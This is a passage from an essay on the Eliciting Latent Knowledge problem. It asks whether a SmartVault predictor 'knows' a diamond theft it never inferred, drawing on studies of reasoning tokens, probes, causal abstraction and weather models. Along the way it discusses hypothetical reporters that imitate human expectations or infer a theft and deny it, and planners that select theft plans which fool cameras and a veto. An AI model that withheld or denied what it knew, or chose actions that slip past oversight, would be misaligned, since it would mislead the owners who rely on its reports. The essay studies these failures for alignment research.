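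Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the model computed at the dots. When they asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, they could read the first number from the activations at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such questions wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. Because the answer was also wrong, it is less likely that the model had computed the sum and the method overlooked it. This is a small real case of something like the unchained version of the theft.

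In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler dots in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. When the model reasoned in writing, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to spread one pass over more positions, whereas writing starts a new pass from an intermediate result.

### Knowing something at a budget

Earlier accounts of limited belief counted applications of chosen rules. For a network we can count the computation it actually does, and nobody has to decide which rules it contains. A definition might be:

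> A system knows p at budget b if it correctly and stably answers the question of whether p is true, within b and without receiving new information about the world.

The system may receive the question, a row of dots or an instruction to think carefully. It may not use a search engine or receive another premise. The question must not reveal the answer, as "Who drove off with the stolen diamond?" would.

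A single correct answer is not enough, because a model that calls every plan a theft would also be right about this one. We should also ask about a matching plan in which one premise is false, for instance because the clamp opens in the vault and the diamond stays behind. "Stably" means the model answers both questions correctly in nearly all repeated runs and for different wordings. The exact threshold is a choice, but 95 runs in 100 would be reasonable. "Within b" allows the system to stop early, by a rule fixed beforehand, since longer reasoning can make answers worse.

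Suppose a language model knows the linking rules and has read a report that contains p1 to p4 among a thousand other facts. We ask it whether anyone has stolen the diamond.

With no tokens before the answer, the model has one forward pass after it reads the question. If it answers yes in 60 runs out of 100, but also in 50 out of 100 for the matching plan, it does not know about the theft without written reasoning. A stronger model might, as the three-step results in *ImplicitHop* suggest, though a long report makes the right facts harder to find.

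With thirty tokens, the model can write, "Clamp holds diamond to insert. Insert goes to bay. Van takes everything in bay. Driver unauthorised. So stolen." If it then gets both plans right in 98 of 100 runs, it knows about the theft when it has thirty tokens to reason with.

The question did part of the work, though, by indicating which facts to look for. If we ask only whether anything is wrong with the plan, thirty tokens are of little use. With a longer budget it could follow every object in the report from start to finish. If there are 200 objects and each takes 50 tokens, it reaches the end after 10,000 tokens, and it will have found the diamond on the van. For this imagined model, the verdicts are:

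| Budget | "Has anyone stolen the diamond?" | "Is anything wrong with this plan?" |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | Not known | Not known |
| 30 written tokens | Known | Not known |
| 10,000 written tokens | Known | Known |

An owner who asks a general question therefore needs a much larger budget than one who already suspects a theft.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

Reasoning also helps when there is nothing to deduce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B obscure factual questions, most of which asked for a single fact. They sampled up to 100 answers per question with reasoning on and off, and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, but the test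 had too few of them for a firm conclusion.

Some of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole improvement. Accuracy fell again when the repetition was very long, and no amount of repetition matched real reasoning.

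The rest seems to come from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. When they put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as thinking about a school can bring back a teacher's name.

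In an earlier paper, *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and others studied facts that a model holds but does not express. They tested whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and compared the knowledge measurable inside the model with the knowledge its outputs express. When the internal measure is higher, they call the difference "hidden knowledge". They found it consistently, though the amount varied. In an extreme case, a model knew an answer perfectly by this test but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts.

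If the budget allows only one immediate answer, such a model does not know the fact. It may still pick out the right answer without any reasoning if we list it among several candidates. But the list narrows the search, as the hint to try 89 does when factoring 8,633. Whether the model counts as knowing the fact therefore depends on whether we ask it to find the answer or to recognise it, so a budget has to specify which.

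### Does reasoning reveal knowledge or create it?

Suppose a model cannot immediately answer whether anyone has stolen the diamond, but answers correctly after writing thirty tokens of reasoning. One could argue that the model already knew the answer and the reasoning revealed it. Its weights did not change and nobody told it anything, so the answer must have come from what it already had.

But proofs and factorisations don't need new information either. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, yet widely used encryption depends on people who see the product not knowing the primes. If an answer counted as already known whenever finding it took no new information, everyone would know all the logical consequences of what they know, which is logical omniscience.

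Someone who needs five seconds to remember a neighbour's surname already knew it, so the alternative view, that reasoning creates the knowledge, is also too strong if it covers every answer that takes time.

Recall gives the strongest support for the view that written reasoning reveals knowledge a model already has. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a way to test this. If reasoning helps a model find stored answers, it should help only with facts the model has stored, whereas if it helps the model derive answers from other facts, it should also help with facts the model hasn't stored. The paper's example of derivation goes from the fact that Oasis formed in Manchester, to a famous club there that hosted early gigs by new bands, to the Boardwalk. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly improves recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026)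 also reports that reasoning helps with knowledge questions, on which models did 6.9 per cent worse on average when they had to leave their reasoning empty.

Even so, reasoning can produce errors as well as uncover what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that models stated while reasoning, and found that when some of these were false, the final answer was much more likely to be false too. The Oasis derivation could also have gone wrong, since Manchester had other clubs. A lucky guess among them would not be knowledge that the model already had. Requiring stable answers removes some lucky guesses, but not those that the model makes every time.

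The theft example requires a short deduction, and "reveals" seems to me the wrong word for it. The model had the premises and could combine them, but if it could not answer at once, it probably had no stored conclusion to reveal. In Audi's terms, it had a disposition to believe that the theft had happened, and then formed the belief.

An experimenter can test whether the written steps helped the model reach its answer by changing "Insert goes to bay" to "Insert stays in vault" and letting the model continue. If the model still answers that someone has stolen the diamond, it may have reached that conclusion before writing anything. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the text, although a model that relies too heavily on what it has written might also abandon a conclusion it had already drawn.

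The case that written reasoning creates knowledge is strongest for open-ended search. A model that spends 10,000 tokens following every object through a plan may find the theft in one run and miss it in another, depending on where it looks and what mistakes it makes. Before the search, it had no conclusion about the theft, and it might never have reached one. There is also no natural point at which to stop, because Le and colleagues' theorem implies that larger token budgets keep making new problems solvable. If we say that a model knows whatever it could work out with unlimited tokens, we are attributing to it something close to Levesque's implicit belief.

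So the absence of new information does not settle the dispute. Written reasoning can reveal knowledge when the fact was already stored, but it creates knowledge when nothing in the network represented the conclusion. The budget-relative definition does not distinguish these cases, because a model that recalls an answer in thirty tokens passes the same test as one that deduces it in thirty tokens. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the network represented before it started writing.

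### The network or the network with its text

Written reasoning also raises the question of whether the model itself has the knowledge, or only the model together with its text. A person who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper knows the product when they finish, but may not know it once someone takes the paper away. Similarly, if we delete the thirty tokens and ask the model again for an immediate answer, it is no better able to answer than it was at the start, because its weights haven't changed and the intermediate conclusions were in the deleted text.

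One could conclude that the network alone never knew about the theft, and that the knowledge belonged to the network and its text together. That seems right, but it counts less against the network than it would against a person. People can do a good deal of serial thinking without paper, whereas an ordinary transformer can return the results of its late layers to its early ones only through text. The network also wrote the text itself. In normal use, people rely on the answers a language model gives when running with its text.

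We can test how much of the conclusion is in the text by giving the thirty tokens to a weaker model that cannot infer the theft. That model could read "So stolen." The test would fail with filler, because another model cannot read the answer from a row of dots. Brauer and colleagues took the activations at the dots in one question and inserted them at the dots in another. With 100 dots, the model switched to the first question's answer in about 13 per cent of trials on simple sums. The results were in the activations that the model keeps for earlier tokens, so here the system that knows the answer must include those activations too.

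The SmartVault's predictor may make its forecasts in one pass, without writing any text that it later reads. If so, all its reasoning has to happen in that pass, which in the unchained version ends without any conclusion about a theft. An attached component that writes thirty tokens could supply the conclusion, but the knowledge would then belong to the enlarged system rather than to the predictor.

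## Does a fine-grained simulation know the larger facts it implies?

The unchained predictor at least represents p1 to p4, so a reporter can infer the theft from them in three short steps. The atoms-only predictor is a fine-grained simulation with no variable for anything larger than an atom, so it gives a reporter no such starting point. But if all the atoms are where the simulation puts them, there is a diamond on the van. A reporter that outputs this might be relaying something the predictor knows, or it might be inferring it.

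### Gliders in a world of cells

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues replace the vault with John Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to specify completely. It takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns behave like objects. A glider, for instance, always has five live cells and travels diagonally.

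The predictor assigns a probability to each possible cell-by-cell history of the grid. When an observation arrives, it discards the histories that do not fit and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they recognise a glider when one square's count falls by five and a neighbouring square's count rises by five.

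Here is a tiny invented case with four histories, in which people have seen a count of 5 in one square at two successive steps:

| What the cells do | Counts | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glider heads north-east | 5, 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A glider heads south-west | 5, 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A "boat", a five-cell pattern that never changes | 5, 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| An "R-pentomino", a five-cell pattern that grows | 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0 |

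The predictor has only lists of live cells, not the names in the table. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the square contains a glider. The direct translator checks each history against a stored description of a glider's cells and adds up the probabilities of those that match, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The human simulator uses only the counts. If people have found that a steady count of five is a boat nine times out of ten, it gives 0.1.

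The predictor would also assign a probability of 0.8 to the square being empty later, because the gliders leave and the boat stays. But it gets that figure by counting live cells in each history, without checking for gliders.

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to compare the length and speed of the two reporters. The direct translator needs the complete cell pattern of every object people talk about, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the description of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator may be both longer and slower than the human simulator. A training method that favours short or fast reporters would then wrongly select the human simulator.

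### Where the diamond is, and what a diamond is

The earlier predictor with one variable for each position (x, y, z) is an easier case, because one of its variables already has the value "diamond". The reporter only has to find that variable and supply the boundaries of places such as the vault.

If the variables describe only atoms, the reporter must also specify what counts as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues briefly consider a predictor that reasons about quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Nobody could write down which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but one could list a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search for a kind of arrangement that fits them all.

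A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, but a description of what to look for can be short because the atoms repeat one small arrangement. A van needs a longer description. It is harder still to tell whether a driver is authorised, because that depends on what the owner agreed to, perhaps before the simulation begins or outside the area it covers. A predictor that models only atoms could therefore determine where the diamond is without determining whether anyone has stolen it. To simplify the question, suppose that the simulation is accurate and includes the owner's records.

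### The case for knowledge and the case against

One argument says that the simulation knows the diamond is on the van:

- The simulation's state fixes the fact, since the atoms could not be exactly where they are without a diamond being on the van.
- A simple function reads the fact off the state.
- A system knows whatever its state fixes and a simple function can read off.

The opposing argument runs:

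- Nothing in the simulation represents the diamond, as distinct from its atoms.
- No part of the computation uses the fact that the diamond is on the van.
- A system knows a fact about an object only if it represents the object or uses the fact.

It is hard to deny that the state determines where the diamond is, and the claim about a simple function is plausible for diamonds. The dispute is mostly about what knowledge requires. One argument for the permissive standard is that we ordinarily say a railway timetable gives the last train home, even if no line is marked "last".

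A defender can also argue that the simulation does represent the diamond. The dots in a newspaper photograph together represent a face, although no single dot does, and perhaps the simulated atoms together represent the diamond in the same way. The atoms also have effects, because deleting them would change the simulation's forecast for a diamond scanner. The critic can answer that the photograph shows a face to people who can recognise faces, which the printing press can't do even though it printed the dots.

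A compromise is to say that knowledge comes in degrees, and that a system knows a fact better the less work it takes to read the fact off. The coordinate predictor would then know where the diamond is better than the atoms-only predictor does. This avoids a sharp line, but it makes how well the predictor knows a fact depend on the questioner's concepts. People who had no word for diamonds and sorted stones by the month they were dug up would find different facts easy to read off.

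### Reading anything from anything

Without the word "simple", the argument for knowledge proves far too much. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a loose enough definition, an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every computation of a certain basic kind. The rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can pair these with the steps of any program. John Searle made a similar argument about a wall in 1992. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that these "triviality" arguments assumed that a computation is just a sequence of states and put very few requirements on the pairing.

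The same trick works for knowledge. Suppose we run a predictor on ten plans, three of which end in theft, and its activations differ from plan to plan. Someone who already knows the outcomes can write a table that labels three sets of activations "theft" and the other seven "no theft". We can then use the table to identify every theft from the network's activations. Another table would let us identify whether the thief is left-handed. An untrained network would work equally well, because all the information about thefts is in the table.

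David Chalmers replied to Putnam in the 1990s that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that do not arise, and that its parts must correspond to the parts of the program. *ELK Thought Dump* describes a similar test for models, in which a program models a hurricane if changing the air pressure at one place in the program has roughly the same effects as that change would have in the real storm. The atoms-only predictor passes this kind of test, but the table of ten plans fails because it has no entry for an eleventh.

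However, *ELK Thought Dump* points out that a model can also reason from effects back to causes. When people see a count of 5 at the second step of the Game of Life, the predictor updates its probabilities for the cells' states at the first step, even though later states in the grid don't affect earlier ones.

Suppose someone claims that a waterfall computes chess moves if we translate its motion correctly. Aaronson replies, in the same 2011 essay as his example about primes, that the claim is empty unless the translation takes less computing power than playing chess does. Otherwise the translation could find the moves without the waterfall.

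This strengthens the case that the atoms-only predictor knows about the diamond. A reporter with access to the predicted atoms only has to look for a diamond among them, whereas a reporter without them would first have to forecast the effects of the whole plan. The predictor, unlike the rock, has already done most of the computation.

### An encrypted record of the theft

Encryption is a problem for any standard that requires only the existence of a function that takes little computation. Suppose the vault's computer holds a several-page file that describes the theft in full, encrypted with a 128-bit key. A short program can decrypt the file almost instantly with the key, but anyone without it would have more than 10³⁸ keys to try.

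The function that reads the theft off the file is short and fast, and it works on every other file encrypted with the same key. So if a system knows whatever a simple function can read from it, the computer knows about the theft even when the only copy of the key is in another country. That seems wrong, because a function can be short and fast yet practically impossible to find.

If the key is also on the computer, and one of its programs uses the key to open the file, encryption no longer makes much difference. Like a compressed file, the encrypted file looks like noise, but the system can read it whenever it needs to. Similarly, one layer of a network could encode a fact in a form that only a particular later layer can decode.

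With a cipher called a one-time pad, the record alone does not even determine the fact. The key is a random series of shifts, one for each letter of the message. For any six scrambled letters, one key gives "stolen" and another gives "secure". The fact can be recovered only from the record and the key together, just as the table of ten plans supplied information that the activations lacked.

The function that finds diamonds among atoms is easier to obtain than an unknown key, because scientists worked out how the atoms in a diamond are arranged without using a predictor, and the same description applies to every plan. But this assumes we can tell which activations stand for which atoms. A trained network might represent the atoms in its own code, which a reporter would have to learn before it could find diamonds.

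### A map from any network to any algorithm

Researchers face the same difficulty when they ask which algorithm a network uses. In one approach, causal abstraction, they look for a map from the network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then copy the part of the activations that the map assigns to one variable from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Replacing Texas with California was a test of this kind. Such a test seems immune to Putnam's trick because it examines what would happen if the activations were different.

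*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations. Finding such a map therefore isn't enough to show that the network uses the algorithm. The main assumptions are that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

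Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond the theorem to networks that cannot do the task. In one, a language model is given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks one. They trained flexible maps from this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. For models with random weights, the swaps changed the output correctly every time. Linear maps came close to this only for a fully trained model.

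*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also relates this kind of result to Putnam and Searle, and accepts that, with no limit on the map, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. In the SmartVault case, if the assumptions hold, an algorithm that forecasts all the sensors and infers the theft along the way maps perfectly onto both the computed predictor and the unchained one.

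One of the experiments suggests a possible solution. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names, and it performed badly on sentences with other names. A map that had found how the network distinguishes the giver from the receiver should have worked for new names. They conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such tests, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Restricting maps to linear functions requires an assumption about how networks store information.

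This gives a more defensible version of the permissive standard. A network's state contains a larger fact in a readable form if someone who doesn't already know the answer in every case can find a function that extracts the fact with little computation and works in new cases. An accurate atoms-only predictor that labels its atoms meets this standard for the diamond. The table of ten plans does not, and neither does the encrypted file for someone without the key. Meeting the standard may not be enough for knowledge, because the critic could still object that only the function groups the atoms into a diamond.

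### Facts that need the simulation to run on

A glider is visible in a single state of the grid, but other facts appear only if the simulation continues. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed the term "weak emergence" for large-scale facts that follow from the small-scale state and the rules but require simulation to derive. For example, the R-pentomino starts with five live cells, throws off debris and gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps. The starting cells and the rules fix that number, but the only known way to find it is to run the pattern.

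A predictor that has only the starting cells and the rules contains no record of step 1,103. Saying that it knew when the pattern would settle would again assume logical omniscience. By contrast, each history in Christiano and colleagues' predictor gives the cells at every step, so a reporter can read facts about later steps up to the point where the histories end. If the atoms-only predictor stops when the van has passed the gate, it has no record of whether the thief sells the diamond a month later. The atoms may determine the answer, but a reporter would have to continue the simulation to find out.

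Some facts about later states can be worked out without simulating every step. One of Christiano and colleagues' sample questions is where an object that moves like a glider will be at step 34 if it is at (4, 10) at step 30. Anyone who recognises a glider can answer (5, 11), because gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps. Dividing 400 by four gives the distance it will move in 400 steps on an empty grid, 100 cells, whereas a simulation that only updates cells has to go through all 400 steps. Representing larger objects can therefore save a great deal of computation, so a network with a limited number of layers may learn to represent them even if nobody asks it to.

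In the Game of Life, different patterns can turn into the same one, so the present state does not always determine the earlier ones. If a simulation overwrites each state with the next, its final state might show a diamond on a van but not whether the diamond came from the pedestal. Theft depends on what happened earlier, so to identify it a reporter may need several states, or a record, such as a log, that happens to survive in the final state.

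### Planets and storms

Real predictors are never perfect simulations, but some forecast physical systems well enough to show which larger facts they come to represent. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of the positions of planets and their suns. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

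Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network was disposed to use this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small share of the true forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Each of five samples gave a different, nonsensical formula. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

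This is good evidence that the network did not use a general law of force to forecast orbits. It does not establish whether someone could have read the forces from the activations. Vafa and colleagues chose their test partly because a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the world from the same activations without showing which one the network uses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbours. The trained network had only a rough map of space, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from it with an R² of 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits of a single planet and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

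The quantities a probe could recover depended on how much of the orbit a network was given. When it was given only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with about 0.9. When it was given 100 positions, the figures were roughly reversed. The difference arises because a network with only two positions needs something like the force to predict the next one, which is approximately twice the present position minus the previous one, plus a correction proportional to the force. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The networks given more positions also made better forecasts.

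Accurate forecasts of a planet's motion don't show which facts about its orbit a network represents. The same motion implies both the force and the ellipse, but the force is easier to read from one network and the ellipse from another. The probes don't prove that either network used the quantity that was easier to read.

Weather models come closer to the atoms-only predictor. GraphCast, a model from DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and forecasts the state six hours later. Its inputs and outputs are physical quantities, such as wind and pressure, at points on a global grid, with no variable for storms. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for representations of storms inside GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild GraphCast's activations at each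 point from a few of 4,096 recurring patterns, called features.

One feature was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone. It scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed storms and false alarms lower the score. The best single activation scored 0.01. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the feature during GraphCast's ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, and a stronger feature produced a stronger storm. Increasing it by 50 per cent produced a physically impossible runaway storm. With smaller changes, Ida still roughly followed its path and died away over land, and its wind and pressure stayed approximately in balance.

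This is much better evidence than a probe alone. Changing one pattern changed the storm as a whole, so GraphCast seems to use something that corresponds to a cyclone and not only pressures and winds at separate points. MacMillan and Ouellette are cautious about how much the result covers, and note that later layers may have repaired some of the damage from their changes. They also found features that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor forecasts. GraphCast might be inferring the extent of the ice because it affects the weather. But they tested only the correlation, and many other things vary with the seasons as sea ice does.

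GraphCast may have no single "cyclone variable". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared the model's features with 205 cyclones. Several features were related to a storm's position, a few of these also followed the shape of its low-pressure area, and information about its intensity was spread over many more. When they trained five autoencoders separately, the individual features differed but the overall arrangement was similar. In deeper layers, the feature that best followed a storm's position matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current one. The forward pass apparently carries the storm forward in time, as a simulation does, while preserving part of the storm's identity.

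*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders may be poorly suited to weather, because they treat a network's activations as a sum of features, while cyclones involve thresholds and effects that level off. It proposes features that can each have their own response curve. This might reveal weather patterns that simpler methods miss, but the results on unrestricted maps suggest that a more flexible method can also find structure that the network does not use.

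GraphCast's training rewards it for representing cyclones, because they shape the winds and pressures it has to forecast. A vault predictor might learn to represent vans for the same reason, but training would not reward it for tracking a diamond that no sensor detects.

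## Must a reporter state consequences the predictor never computed?

A predictor may never infer that someone has stolen the diamond if training doesn't reward it for doing so. The owner then has to decide what to expect of a reporter. The formal statement of the ELK problem gives a partial answer.

### What the problem statement requires

Christiano and colleagues compare two models. The "unaligned benchmark" is the model people would train if they did not need answers from it, which in the SmartVault is the predictor without a reporter. The modified model has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question in ordinary language after it has produced everything else. A solution to ELK supplies the modified design and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained model must then meet three conditions:

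- It runs in a similar time to the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
- When someone asks it a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

The last condition rules out answers the model knows to be worse, but it does not require the best answer anyone could derive. If the unchained predictor doesn't know about the theft and the reporter hasn't worked it out either, the reporter can leave out the theft and still meet the condition.

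"It" in this condition refers to the whole modified model, including the reporter, so a reporter that inferred the theft and then denied it would break the condition even though the predictor never inferred it. The wording also leaves a loophole in the computed version. No forecast in that version depends on inferring the theft, so a new training procedure could produce a predictor with the same loss that no longer infers it. That model would meet all three conditions by knowing less, which is presumably not what anyone wants from a solution.

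### Seven signs that a model knew

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and leave the final verdict to human judgement, but they list seven informal features. If a model gives a bad answer when a better one exists, and all seven features are present, they would count this as compelling evidence that the model knew the better answer. Here the bad answer is that nobody has stolen the diamond.

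| Feature | Unchained version | Computed version |
|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world | Yes | Yes |
| The two answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The theft has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes | Yes |
| The model understands how people talk about theft | Only with an addition to the story | Only with an addition to the story |
| The best forecasts depend on whether there is a theft | Arguably | Arguably |
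| Something in the computation reliably tracks the theft, and the loss is lower because it does | No | It tracks the theft, but this does not lower the loss |
| On this plan, the forecasts score better than they would if there were no theft, because of that same part of the computation | Better, but not for that reason | Better, but not for that reason |

The first three are easy. A stolen diamond has familiar effects, such as an insurance claim, even if no sensor records any of them during this plan. The fourth needs an added assumption, because the predictor as described handles only sensor readings. Suppose it also forecasts the guards' radio conversations and has learned from them how people talk about theft, but the plan ends before any guard notices this theft.

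The fifth is less clear. No sensor responds to theft as such, but most changes that would make this not a theft would also change a reading. If the clamp opened, the strain gauge would show it, and if the driver were authorised, the badge reader would log a valid badge. The best forecasts therefore differ between worlds with the theft and worlds where one of p1 to p4 is false, but they would be the same if the owner had secretly sold the stone to the driver.

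The unchained version clearly fails the sixth feature. Its closest match to a feature that tracks the theft is the combination of p1 to p4, which an outside probe could add up. But each of the four facts lowers the loss through its own sensor, and the predictor gains nothing from the combination's correlation with thefts. The unchained version fails the seventh feature for the same reason.

But the computed version also fails the sixth test. Its activations represent the theft, but none of its forecasts depend on that representation. Since this predictor has computed the conclusion, failing the sixth test can't be enough to show that a predictor lacks the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say that the features are not necessary for knowledge, and allow that a case might have all seven and still not seem like knowledge.

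The list is a way to find counterexamples that nobody would dispute, and the unchained theft is open to dispute. Christiano and colleagues expected arguments over borderline knowledge to matter only once some method could handle the clear cases, and they would consider such a method significant progress.

### Deductions that the predictor did not make

In an appendix to the same work, Christiano and colleagues discuss predictors that reason, and they expect deduction to need no special technique. They see a predictor that deduces sentences in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") as much like one that updates probabilities in a Bayes net. In both cases they hope to train a direct translator that can interpret the predictor's internal language. They think the argument should still work if the predictor uses heuristics to choose its next deduction, though they would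 want to check this after solving simpler cases.

That covers deductions the predictor has made. A predictor that chooses its deductions will leave others unmade, and a translator cannot translate a sentence the predictor never derived. The translator can report that the insert is in the bay and that the clamp is shut, but it cannot report a theft, because the predictor has no sentence about one.

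The reporter may still be able to report the theft, because the direct translator answers from whichever variables of the human's Bayes net a person would have used. If the owner would answer a question about theft by considering where the insert is, whether the clamp is shut, what is on the van and who is driving, the reporter can set those variables from p1 to p4 and reason from them as the owner would. It then reports the theft without going beyond its original job. This method covers consequences that a person would draw from the right facts, but not a conclusion a thousand steps away.

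If the owner's net has a single variable for theft instead, the translator needs a function that sets this variable directly from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot precisely specify what such functions should do, so they leave open whether the function may combine four facts.

They come closer to asking for new reasoning when they discuss a predictor that uses an inner model of the world to decide what to work out on a scratchpad. They would like the predictor's own reasoning to use that model to answer questions. In the vault example, the predictor would use its existing machinery to work out whether there is a theft. They offer only preliminary ideas about how to train for this.

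### The case against coverage

Coverage is the requirement that a reporter state relevant consequences even if the predictor never computed them. One objection is that a reporter that omits these consequences isn't withholding anything. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) treat lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false, and an honest model as one that is truthful to the best of its knowledge. By this definition, a reporter is honest if it passes on everything the predictor worked out. Christiano and colleagues say that to show a method has failed, one must show that the model hid something and that what it hid matters. The theft matters, but it doesn't meet this test because a model can't hide what it never computed.

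This objection is a better defense of a reporter that stays silent than of one that answers "no." If the owner asks whether anyone has stolen the diamond, a predictor that never chained its inferences together hasn't concluded that the answer is "no" either, so the accurate reply is that it has reached no conclusion.

A requirement to state every relevant consequence also has no obvious stopping point. Asking only about theft narrows which consequences are relevant, but it doesn't limit how long it may take to find them. Suppose the predictor represents a public key and a message to the driver encrypted with that key, which together determine what the message says. If the message is an instruction to take the diamond, the reporter would have to break the encryption to meet the requirement.

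The most important practical objection is that requiring a reporter to state consequences the predictor never computed makes honesty depend on capability. A reporter could count as dishonest because it is poor at logic, and a faster processor could make it more honest. When a reporter misses a theft, the owner needs to know whether it failed to report a conclusion or failed to draw one, because the first fault calls for different training and the second may only call for more computation.

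Ordinary training can already reward a reporter for drawing conclusions the predictor never drew. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that the reporter isn't punished for harmless differences from human answers. In a training example where the van doors are open and a person can see the diamond inside, that person will judge "stolen" to be better than "no conclusion", whether or not the predictor had put the facts together. A reporter that can combine the facts itself therefore avoids the penalty. Telling whether an answer rests on the predictor's inference or the reporter's is a separate problem.

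Opponents of coverage can also argue on safety grounds that a system cannot deliberately exploit a fact it has not worked out. If no system in the vault has inferred the theft, none is plotting it, so a reporter that passes on all existing knowledge would still expose every deliberate betrayal.

### Thefts that survive the search

That last argument is right about plots, but a theft can happen without one. A brute-force planner can keep a plan that ends in theft even though neither the planner nor the predictor has inferred the theft.

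Suppose 150 plans look good on camera, of which 100 are thefts and 50 leave the diamond with its owner. The predictor has worked out that 95 of the 100 are thefts. The reporter passes on all 95 conclusions and raises no false alarms, so the owner vetoes those 95 plans. Of the 55 that remain, 5 are thefts that neither the predictor nor the reporter inferred.

A reporter that catches 95 per cent of thefts lowers the owner's chance of getting one from 2 in 3, but the chance is still 1 in 11 even if the planner picks at random from the plans that pass. Testing the reporter only on thefts that the predictor had worked out would not reveal this risk. The reporter would get a perfect score, because the veto removes all of those thefts and the only ones left are those the predictor had not worked out.

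The result gets worse if there are more ways to fake success than to achieve it. Here the reporter always catches 95 per cent of thefts and there are always 50 honest plans:

| Theft plans that look good | Thefts that pass | All plans that pass | Share that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 550 | 91% |

A real planner would also choose the highest-scoring plan, not a random one. If a spotless replica scores slightly higher on camera than a dusty real diamond, the planner will choose a theft plan whenever one passes.

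Christiano and colleagues describe a related problem in which a marketer picks the one ten-second advertisement that will eventually make a viewer devote their life to manufacturing paperclips. Their form of ELK would not detect this, because the viewer could not recognise the manipulation even with full information about events they understand. Christiano and colleagues instead rely on such harm being rare unless somebody selects for it. Most advertisements that look equally good to the viewer do not have this effect, so an AI system could compare the chosen advertisement's outcome with theirs.

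The owner could try something similar by choosing at random among the plans that pass. In the first row of the table, this stops the planner from favouring the dust-free replica and brings the risk back to 1 in 11. In the last row it hardly helps, because most of the plans that look good end in theft.

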